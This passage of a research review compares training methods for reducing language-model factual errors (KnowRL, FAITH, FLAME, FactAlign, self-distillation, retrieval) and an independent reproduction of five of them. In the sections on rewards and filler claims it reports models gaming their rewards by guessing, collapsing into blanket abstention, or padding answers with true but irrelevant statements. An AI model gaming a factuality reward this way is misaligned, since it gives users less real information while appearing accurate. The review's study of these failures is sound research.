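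KnowRL reduced wrong answers almost entirely by making the model abstain more often. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%. After training, the model was right on fewer than 3% of the questions it attempted. With a confidence threshold of two-thirds, it should have declined nearly all the questions, but it answered 59%.

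The researchers also changed the reward for abstaining from 1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess, which scored better, and wrong answers ended at 78.7%. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who used a small positive reward, instead saw wrong answers fall sharply within the first 40 training steps and accuracy begin to climb only later, so their model learned to decline faster than it learned to answer correctly.

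### Checking the reasoning as well

KnowRL also splits the model's reasoning into atomic claims and rewards the share that a knowledge base supports. This did not clearly help. Training the same model without this part of the reward raised its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 57.7% to 60.7%, but lowered it on the Chinese version of the test from 58.3% to 41.0%. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only accurate reasoning and correct formatting, the model made more errors on SimpleQA than when they rewarded formatting alone.

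Wang, Yang and colleagues also found mixed results. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved answers drawn from a supplied document but made answers on LongFact less accurate. They suggest that the checker penalised tentative statements that the model later corrected. They chose to check a short summary of the reasoning instead, which used fewer resources.

Li and Ng had more success with a method that acts on individual sentences. Their checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score is added to the reward for the final answer. The method then reverses the advantage of any contradicted sentence in a good answer, so training makes that sentence less likely. It also reverses the advantage of any supported sentence in a bad answer, which makes that sentence more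 likely. Trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 36.7% to 54.0% on TruthfulQA and from 38.4% to 64.7% on HaluEval. In a separate comparison, the method beat a version of GRPO that used the same sentence scores in the reward but did not reverse any advantages, so adjusting individual sentences seems to help.

These methods need reliable evidence for each training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (July 2026) criticises earlier work for depending on external knowledge to detect errors, and proposes a version of GRPO based on self-consistency between reasoning steps. This approach could make training cheaper, but like self-rewarding, it would miss errors that the model always repeats.

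### Telling the model what it knows

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts an estimate of the model's knowledge into the prompt. The model first answers each training question six times. It counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as answering honestly if all six mean the same thing. The prompt then describes in words which of the four possible combinations applies. For a new question, a separate model predicts the combination, and another model uses retrieved passages to correct the answer.

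Training uses PPO with a learned reward model. The target reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds between −2 and +2 points for the knowledge state. In the published formula, the knowledge-state points depend only on the question, so they cannot by themselves favour one answer over another.

That may be why reinforcement learning added little. On three sets of questions, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.5% of those it was judged to know after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and 72.3% after fine-tuning with the knowledge state in the prompt. PPO raised this to 73.8%, and retrieval raised it to 74.3%. Retrieval sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but on TriviaQA, 87% of its changes corrected a wrong answer.

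### Other skills and computing costs

Reported effects on other skills are mostly small, and some of the tests have few questions. TruthRL raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 83.0% to 84.6%. KnowRL lowered the distilled Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 40.9% to 36.9% and raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition by one problem. When Ren and colleagues averaged five attempts per question, both scores rose slightly. In the trials by Wang, Yang and colleagues, MiMo, a 7-billion-weight model, improved from 39.2% to 52.5% on the same competition, while Qwen3 4B fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. They suspect that their mathematics data was worse than the data Qwen3's developers used.

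The checker can need nearly as much computing power as the model in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 32 H100 graphics processors to extract and verify claims, and another 40 to train the model and generate its answers. Their DPO run used 16 for training, but it also needed checked answers beforehand. Binary RAR needs less computing power because it checks the whole answer in one pass. Running on eight H100s, its checker processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

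Most of this computation happens during training, but FAITH also has to run two models for every answer, or three if it uses retrieval. Estimating the knowledge state from six sampled answers instead of with a separate model raised Llama's score without retrieval from 73.8% to 75.1%, but required six extra answers to every question.

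## Experiments that compare the routes on the same model

The trials so far used different models, questions and checkers, so their reported gains do not show which route works best. A fairer comparison applies two or more routes to the same model and scores each version on the same test. Most researchers who have done this compared retrieval with some form of fine-tuning as ways to give a model facts it lacked. Fewer have asked which route most reduces a model's false statements on subjects its training did not cover.

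### Searching the articles or training on them

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of giving the same Wikipedia articles to three models with 7 billion weights each (Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2). Retrieval put up to five passages in the prompt. Unsupervised fine-tuning continued pre-training on the articles, training the models to predict the next token, with no example questions.

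The first tests covered knowledge that was probably already in the models' training data, using five subjects from MMLU, such as anatomy and prehistory. Averaged over all models, subjects and prompt formats, accuracy was 54.0% for the unmodified models, 55.4% after fine-tuning, 60.1% with retrieval and 59.3% with both. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons. These figures slightly overstate retrieval's advantage, because they use whichever number of retrieved passages worked best in each case, and no single number was reliably best. In one test, Orca 2 scored 60.7% on anatomy without retrieval but 58.5% with four passages.

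The test of new knowledge used 910 multiple-choice questions, written by GPT-4, about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | At the start | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned on articles and ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
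| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection, which favoured retrieval, but the gap between retrieval and fine-tuning is still very large. After training on the articles without paraphrases, Llama 2 scored below chance. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, but ten paraphrases closed only about a quarter of the gap at best.

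Training on more varied rewrites closes more of the gap with retrieval. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, each rewritten up to 40 times in four styles, including questions and answers. The model then answered almost as accurately as it did when a search fetched the best-matching article. Without the question-and-answer style, it only approached the accuracy of retrieval with short extracts, which was clearly lower. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rewrites, so the first result may be partly due to training on questions similar to those in the test.

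Abonizio and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered accuracy on seven unrelated tests, such as school science, more than almost all training methods did. But their system put news into the prompt for every question, including the science ones. A system that searched only when necessary would avoid most of this harm.

In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2 7B on questions about events from 2024. Average accuracy was 29% without fine-tuning or retrieval, 35% after unsupervised fine-tuning, 69% with retrieval and 84% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

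However, the supervised models had a big advantage. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had each written two questions from every passage. Yang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so training probably covered many of the tested facts. The supervised models also practised the multiple-choice format for 20 epochs and picked options through an added output layer, whereas the models with retrieval were given three worked examples. The result suggests that a model can learn facts from questions about them, but it provides little evidence about how well training works for passages without such questions, or when the model has to write its own answers.

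### Memorising an answer without learning the fact

Companies that sell access to their models also sell fine-tuning, often without disclosing how it works. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's services to fine-tune five models on question-and-answer pairs. Some pairs covered recent news or invented people. Others changed information the model had already learned, such as a medical guideline or the name of a function in a programming library. The table shows the accuracy of the OpenAI models after training.

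| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, question as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, question reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, date moved to the future | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people, question reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Changed guideline, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Renamed function, used in code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

The right response in the third row is to decline. One model learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, then gave the same figure for that day in a later year. The models also failed to combine facts. After learning the weights of two invented people, they were no better overall at saying who was heavier. Google's Gemini 1.5 models could hardly memorise the pairs, recalling at most 6% of the news answers and of the details about invented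 people.

Wu and colleagues changed only the number of epochs from the default settings, so better settings might have helped, especially for Gemini. They also didn't test retrieval, so their results show how poorly these services taught facts in 2024 but don't show how much better retrieval would have done. The results also show that a test should never reuse the wording of the training questions.

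### Learning from a copy that can see the document

Later researchers narrowed the gap with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has the document in its prompt. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, first had a model write questions and answers about each document. For every token of an answer, the copy then read the document, the question x and the answer so far, while the model in training, the student, read only the question and the answer so far. Training minimised the gap between their predictions:

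loss = (1/n) Σ KL(P_copy(yₜ | document, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), summed over t = 1 to n

Suppose the answer is "The bridge opened in 1932". The copy and the student largely agree on the first four words, so nearly all the loss comes from the date. Ordinary SFT would also push the student towards that exact wording, although many other wordings would also be correct. Self-distillation therefore teaches the fact while changing less of the model's other behaviour.

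The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first column of figures averages results across four collections of about 200 documents each, taken from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

| Version | Four collections | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training or documents | 35.6% | 53.0% |
| SFT | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Self-distillation | 88.4% | 73.7% |
| Retrieval | 89.2% | 79.5% |
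| Self-distillation and retrieval | 90.0% | 82.1% |

Self-distillation almost matched retrieval on direct questions but not on HotpotQA questions, which each require several facts. For a collection no longer than a few novels, Kujanpää and colleagues generated roughly 150 training questions per document and trained for 24 hours on one GPU. This is far more work than building a search index for the same text, which takes very little time.

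Llama 3 8B became slightly less accurate when it was trained on answers written by Llama 3 70B instead of its own, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch in style. Only the smallest model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, learned more from a larger model's answers than from its own.

On scientific papers, training still falls well short of putting the right paper in the prompt. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on one document at a time and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers. Llama scored 76.4 with the right paper in its prompt. Without it, Llama scored 14.8 before training, 48.5 after SFT, 44.2 after a standard form of self-distillation, and 55.8 after the study's new method. The new method closed two-thirds of the gap for Llama and about half for Qwen. A real search would sometimes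 fetch the wrong paper, so the gap between training and ordinary retrieval may be smaller.

Cho and colleagues also found that on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the practice answers, did worse than the standard form, scoring 39.0 for Llama. If the right answer is the code ABCD and the student starts with X, training can only teach it what should follow X, so it can't practise B until it has learned to write A. The usual on-policy loss also weights each token by the probability that the student already gives it, so training barely raises the probability of tokens from an unfamiliar fact. Their method therefore lets the copy choose more of the tokens where it and the student disagree most. On-policy training is useful for selecting among answers that a model already gives, but it is a poor way to teach new facts.

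Training a model on new facts can also weaken its other abilities. In the trials by Kujanpää and colleagues, accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 38.3% to 31.9% after SFT and to 34.0% after self-distillation. A larger training run that also kept the student's answers to general prompts unchanged reached 37.9% and did slightly better than retrieval on the four collections.

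*MixSD* (2026) reports much bigger losses. After SFT on invented facts, Qwen3 8B recalled all of them, but its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 72.2% to 46.1%. The paper's method picks each token of a training answer at random from two copies of the model, one that has seen the fact and one that has not, so the text stays close to what the model would normally write. With an equal mix, recall was 97% and the general average was 72.4%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, still saw its average fall from 56.5% to 40.3%. Recall was tested on the training questions, so some of it may be the kind of memorisation that Wu and colleagues found.

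### Using retrieval and training together

Whether training helps a model that also has retrieval seems to depend on the kind of training. In the 2023 tests on current events, unsupervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy with retrieval for all three models. Kujanpää and colleagues found that the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 with retrieval had an average accuracy on the four collections of 86.8% before training, 83.1% after SFT and 88.0% after self-distillation. In *Stable-RAG* (2026), SFT lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B with retrieval from 45.7% to 42.1%, mainly because of a large fall on TriviaQA.

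SFT can help if the training examples resemble real search results. Kujanpää and colleagues included irrelevant documents in the training prompts and sometimes left out the right one. Accuracy with retrieval rose from 78.6% to 82.4% on Reddit posts, which are easy to confuse with one another, but fell slightly on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

Developers can also train the search model. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that training the search and answer models separately, together or in two phases gave about equal gains. The three methods needed considerably different amounts of computation, so the choice depends mostly on how much computation each needs and what data is available.

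### Why accurate examples made a model less accurate

The experiments above test a model on the facts it was supposed to learn, but *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also tests other subjects. In a pilot, they trained versions of Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people, then tested every version on the same 183 other people with FActScore, an automatic fact checker. One DPO version used pairs of the model's own answers, chosen using FActScore. The other treated every retrieval-aided answer as better than the model's own, without scoring either.

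| Version of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on its retrieval-aided answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-aided answers to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

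Retrieval improved accuracy far more than any training did. Lin and colleagues trained the model on biographies it had written with retrieved documents, which were more accurate than those it wrote without them. After this training, the model became less accurate when writing without documents. They attribute this to facts in the biographies that the model did not know, which taught it to state details it could not recall. The controlled experiments on fine-tuning found the same harm from unfamiliar facts.

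The evidence on SFT is weak. The two versions differ by only 2.2 points on 183 biographies, and training on the model's own answers didn't help either. The DPO result is much less likely to be due to chance. The DPO version stated 11 more wrong facts per biography than the version that had SFT on retrieval-aided answers, and slightly fewer correct ones. The preferred answers differed from the rejected ones largely in the detail that came from the documents. DPO strengthens such differences, but without documents the model could only imitate that detail by inventing it.

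Self-distillation also trains a model to answer as if it had read documents, but it raised accuracy. Much of the difference comes from how the models were tested. Kujanpää and colleagues asked about the documents used in training, so any fact the model absorbed could raise its score. Lin and colleagues asked about people who were not in the training set, so only the habit of giving such details carried over. None of the self-distillation studies measured false statements about unfamiliar subjects, so a model trained that way might have the same problem.

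### Helpfulness and wrong facts in a larger model

Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B as a general assistant. Their standard recipe was SFT on human-written answers, followed by one round of the self-rewarding loop, with answers ranked for helpfulness.

FLAME changes both SFT and DPO, but only for prompts that the model classifies as needing factual answers. For those prompts, the SFT examples are answers that the pre-trained model itself writes after seeing five similar human examples. DPO uses extra pairs of answers, ranked by the share of facts that a retrieval-based checker supports. Lin and colleagues dropped any of these pairs whose answers differed in helpfulness by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so that training for accuracy would not make answers less helpful.

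The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with the standard recipe as the opponent. The last three columns are for biographies.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Win rate | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, with examples in the prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Same, then helpfulness DPO (standard recipe) | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
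| Same SFT, then fact-only DPO | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Same SFT, then DPO on both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT, then helpfulness DPO | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary DPO made the model much more helpful but added about eight wrong facts per biography. Fact-only DPO removed about three but improved helpfulness less. The full FLAME recipe was about as helpful as the standard recipe, with 6.5 fewer wrong facts and slightly more correct ones. Most of the factual improvement came from changing SFT, which alone raised the FActScore by 4.0 points. Adding only the factual pairs raised it by 2.6.

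The model trained with FLAME was still less precise than it was before post-training. It scored 47.9, compared with 53.1 for the pre-trained model with examples, and gave twice as many wrong facts. FLAME is better described as a way to limit the accuracy lost when turning a model into an assistant.

Sorting the prompts mainly affected helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues applied the factual pairs to every prompt, the FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8 but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Leaving sentences such as "Of course" out of the fact-check lowered the FActScore to 42.9, probably because the model was bad at picking out the sentences to check.

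### How much of the effect is length

Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong, and judges of helpfulness tend to prefer them. Ordinary DPO made biographies 22% longer, with a net addition of 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones. About 30% of the net addition was therefore correct, well below the rate before DPO. One would expect this if the model generates its most certain details first and then fills the extra space with less certain ones.

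But length cannot be the whole explanation, and the content of the extra text matters more. On 241 factual prompts drawn from AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO made answers 64% longer, yet the FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. Fact-only DPO made answers 23% longer, while the number of wrong facts fell from 29.0 to 19.0.

FLAME also seems to do more than shorten answers. Its biographies contained 54 facts on average, compared with 60 for the standard recipe, but more of them were correct. In Lin and colleagues' examples, a version trained with the factual pairs wrote briefly about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew and at length about the famous actor Ji Sung. A stronger test would make the two answers in every pair the same length, so that DPO could not learn to prefer longer or shorter ones.

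### Old models, biographies and a substitute for RLHF

FLAME also improved on the standard recipe outside biographies, raising FActScore from 41.6 to 48.7 on the 241 factual prompts and from 52.9 to 58.9 on FAVA, a set of 141 questions that require knowledge. But the argument against human-written examples depends heavily on biographies. Replacing those examples with the model's own answers raised the score after SFT by 4.8 points on biographies and 2.8 on the factual prompts, and made no real difference on FAVA. The pilot, which was the only part of the study to include retrieval, used biographies alone.

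The study is also weak evidence about RLHF. Lin and colleagues used DPO instead, with the model's own judgements rather than people's. They did test Llama-2-chat 70B, which Meta trained with RLHF. It beat the standard recipe in 66% of comparisons but gave 43.6 wrong facts per biography, more than any other version. That fits the pattern of helpfulness and errors rising together, but Meta used different data, so the cause could be something other than RLHF. The DPO result also doesn't show how well reinforcement learning could do. On the newer Qwen3 8B, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced wrong claims far more using reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward than using DPO.

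The results could be different for newer models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had stored far fewer facts than current frontier models, so human-written examples would contain fewer facts that are new to a frontier model and might do less harm. Retrieval should also add less on well-known subjects, where a frontier model makes fewer errors. It should keep its advantage on events after a model's training data ends, because a model that has stored more old facts still lacks the new ones.

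## An independent attempt to reproduce five methods

FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues all did well in their developers' trials, but no model or test set was used in all of those trials. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce the five methods. They rebuilt each one in a setup close to the original, then applied all five to one model and scored the results the same way. They could not fully reproduce any of the methods, and on the common benchmark none clearly beat the same model without the added training.

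### FLAME and FactAlign in their original setups

Lin and colleagues had released no code or trained models for FLAME, so Amatya and colleagues retrained four versions of Llama 2 70B on data they rebuilt from published sources. They also had to replace the reward models. The fine-tuned model judged the helpfulness of its own answers, and a newer version of GPT-4 determined the win rates. The table compares their results with the published ones. The FActScores are for biographies, and the win rates are against the standard recipe.

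| Version of Llama 2 70B | FActScore, published | FActScore, reproduced | Win rate, published | Win rate, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| SFT, then DPO (standard recipe) | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

FLAME again beat the standard recipe on factuality, but by 2.6 points instead of the original 5.6. It had a similar lead on factual prompts from AlpacaEval and none on FAVA. Most of the original gain came from changing the SFT examples, which added only 0.7 points here. The rest of the 2.6-point lead came from the DPO stage, where the standard recipe lost 2.3 points and FLAME only 0.4, so full FLAME ended barely above ordinary SFT.

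The attempt did not reproduce the finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. The win rate was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original. The substitute reward models may explain some of that gap.

FactAlign released its trained Llama 3 8B, which had a precision of 73.0% on 190 prompts, compared with 67.5% for the model it started from. This gain is close to the published one. On average, answers had about two more supported claims and three fewer unsupported ones. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2), and by 3.1 points when a fixed copy of Wikipedia replaced web search.

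Retraining FactAlign on Gemma 2B instead lowered F1@100 from 42.8 to 40.1. This run left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen's own version also did slightly worse without it, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

### The three reinforcement learning methods

Ren and colleagues had released a trained KnowRL model, and the attempt reproduced its main reported gain. On 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 10% to 93%, so it went from nine correct and 440 wrong answers to two correct and 33 wrong. That is arguably an improvement, but the model has not become more knowledgeable.

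Amatya and colleagues also trained KnowRL themselves in five configurations. In four of them, the model declined 97–100% of questions by the end of training. The reward makes this likely, because answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, and a small model's confidence in an obscure fact is rarely that high. Wei, Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they gave abstentions half a point.

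The fifth run followed the published recipe most closely, starting with some supervised fine-tuning and using a tenth of the learning rate in the released code. Its model went to the opposite extreme, declining only 0.2% of questions. Presumably it abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstention. The released code also had a formatting error that cut the number of facts the checker found in the model's reasoning from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. Fixing the error did not prevent the collapse into refusal.

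The reproduction of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, differed most from the original. It ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and it trained an adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The first run also omitted the relevance term from the reward. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on factual prompts, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original. The number of supported claims fell by about a tenth, whereas it rose in the original. A second run with the full reward gave much the same results.

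The short reinforcement learning run, in which the average reward rose by only 0.014, can explain only part of the gap at most, because the gap had already opened before that run began. In the original, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision by about 10 points on both kinds of prompt. The reproduction used the same 3,000 examples for that stage, and precision changed by 0.2 points. Either the adapter learned much less than full training would have, or the two teams' scoring differed enough to matter. The teams also got different precision scores for the untrained model on biographies, 26% in one case and 35% in the other.

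Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH without its final retrieval stage, because the training data and Llama 3 settings for that stage were not available in time. Reinforcement learning added 0.33 points to precision on questions the model was judged to know, compared with 1.2 points in the published version without retrieval. The estimate of what the model knew was useful, since the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones. But the model almost never declined a question, even though the estimator classed 17% to 56% of each test set as unknown.

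### One model, four test sets

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They tested the adapters on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions, about 490 biographies and about 250 factual prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o graded the short answers. VeriScore checked the long ones, and a language model then removed claims that did not address the prompt. The last two columns give F1@K for the remaining claims, with K set to 20 for biographies and 19 for the other prompts.

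| Version | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: F1 | Factual prompts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

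FactGRPO's lead of 0.017 on biographies is statistically significant, and so is KnowRL's lower score. FAITH also had significantly higher precision on biographies when irrelevant claims were excluded, at 37% compared with 28%. This is an artefact of its very short answers, which contained 0.4 supported claims on average. Supervised fine-tuning on short answers cut its biographies from 274 words to three, and reinforcement learning did not lengthen them again.

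Two of the methods, FactGRPO and FAITH, made the model much less reliable on SimpleQA, even though they raised its percentage of correct answers. Per 1,000 questions, the untrained model gave 34 correct answers and 154 wrong ones, FactGRPO gave 52 correct and 534 wrong, and FAITH gave 49 correct and 951 wrong. Both methods did worse than the untrained model under any scoring rule that deducts at least a tenth of a point for a wrong answer.

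FactGRPO had low accuracy on TruthfulQA, but it declined more questions and its wrong answers fell from 48% to 40%. Its training examples were all long answers, and it performed poorly on short questions. Its answers to SimpleQA questions were almost five times as long as the untrained model's.

### Filler claims and other faults in the rewards

A filler claim is a true statement that doesn't address the prompt. In the first FactGRPO run, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The explanation was accurate, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. The relevance term could have added at most 0.1, so the model would have gained little by staying on the subject. Another answer, to a prompt about a humorist called Shaolin, described the Shaolin Temple instead and scored 0.84.

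Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, had already found that models trained to state the obvious, or to repeat one safe fact in different words, could score above 80% on factual precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. They proposed counting only claims that are informative and do not follow from one another. VeriScore has no such filter. Amatya and colleagues found that it counted bare song titles as supported claims, and near-identical statements that a woman was a community leader as separate claims.

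So the FactGRPO reward can be hacked, and it rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. It is less clear whether training taught the model to exploit this. On biographies, filler made up about 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims, and about 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1. On the other factual prompts, the number of filler claims rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw their model learn to pad its answers, but they trained it for much longer.

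The factuality term in KnowRL's reward looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so it contributes nothing on open-ended prompts, which have no title. FAITH's reward accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer, which can favour short answers, but its short training examples are a more direct cause of the three-word biographies.

Amatya and colleagues then scored every method's answers with every method's reward. If training had worked as intended, each method's answers should at least have scored higher than the untrained model's on that method's own reward. FLAME's answers scored lower, and KnowRL's scored about the same. FactGRPO's scored higher, but mainly because only its answers were in the required format. Only FactAlign showed a gain that was not due to formatting, and it was small.

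Most of the rewards hardly went up, which makes reward hacking a less likely explanation for the disappointing results. For FLAME and KnowRL at least, the simpler explanation is that training did not optimise the reward very far.

### Offline and on-policy training

FLAME and FactAlign train offline, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH train on-policy. Neither group did better than the untrained model, and the two large losses on TruthfulQA both came from on-policy methods. However, both losses appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, when accuracy was already down to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH.

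For methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage made little difference. It changed accuracy on short answers by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three, and none of these changes was significant. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning corrected 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers but made 42 right ones wrong. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between offline and on-policy training matters little, because supervised fine-tuning has already set the format and length of the answers. They may be right, but neither kind of training did much here, so the comparison is a weak test of which works better. It does not outweigh the large advantage that Wei, Yang and colleagues found for on-policy training over DPO.

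### How far the automatic scores can be trusted

Some scoring choices changed the results more than any of the four methods that write long answers did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other factual prompts. Grading TruthfulQA with a different language model changed up to a third of the labels. Running the same claim extractor twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

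F1@K scores also depend heavily on the constant K. It is usually a median across the models under test, so adding a model can change every model's score. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. Adding the second FactGRPO run raised the median from 20 to 23, and with K at 23, FactGRPO's lead of 0.017 was no longer significant.

Changing K moved the scores a lot but left the order of the methods almost unchanged, and the big losses on TruthfulQA appeared with both graders. Changing the evidence did alter the order. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. Because the fall was uneven, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model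 to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. Whether FactGRPO improves on the untrained model therefore depends partly on which evidence one considers the better test.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *UFO*, a 2024 study cited in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), also showed that verdicts depend on the source the checker receives. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), one evaluation kept 7,158 claims from VeriScore and 16,263 from another extractor. For summaries, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that every automatic measure it tested did much worse on cases that surface features could not settle.

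To check VeriScore's accuracy, two of the researchers behind the reproduction independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each version of the model, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not really claims. Where they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time.

The two annotators agreed with the checker on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it underestimates precision. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, the true precision would be around 57% instead of 35%. The checker would also understate differences between models, showing a real gain of 10 points as about 6. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but it suggests that the checker could hide a modest improvement, though not one of 20 points. The relevance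 filter had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so answers contain less filler than the automatic figures suggest.

### Limits, replies and other tests

The common benchmark could detect a difference of 0.017 on biographies, so a gain as large as the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported would have been obvious. The main doubts concern the training. Amatya and colleagues used one small model, trained adapters instead of all the weights, and ran each method only once, on a reduced budget. All the training for the benchmark took about 140 GPU hours. A different random seed might have changed the results, and they did not measure by how much.

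The benchmark is also a poor test of FLAME in particular. FLAME relies on answers the model wrote itself, but here the training answers came from people and from Llama 2 70B, a much larger model. FLAME is also meant for pre-trained models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already an assistant. The 70B reproduction is a fairer test, and there FLAME kept about half of its factual advantage.

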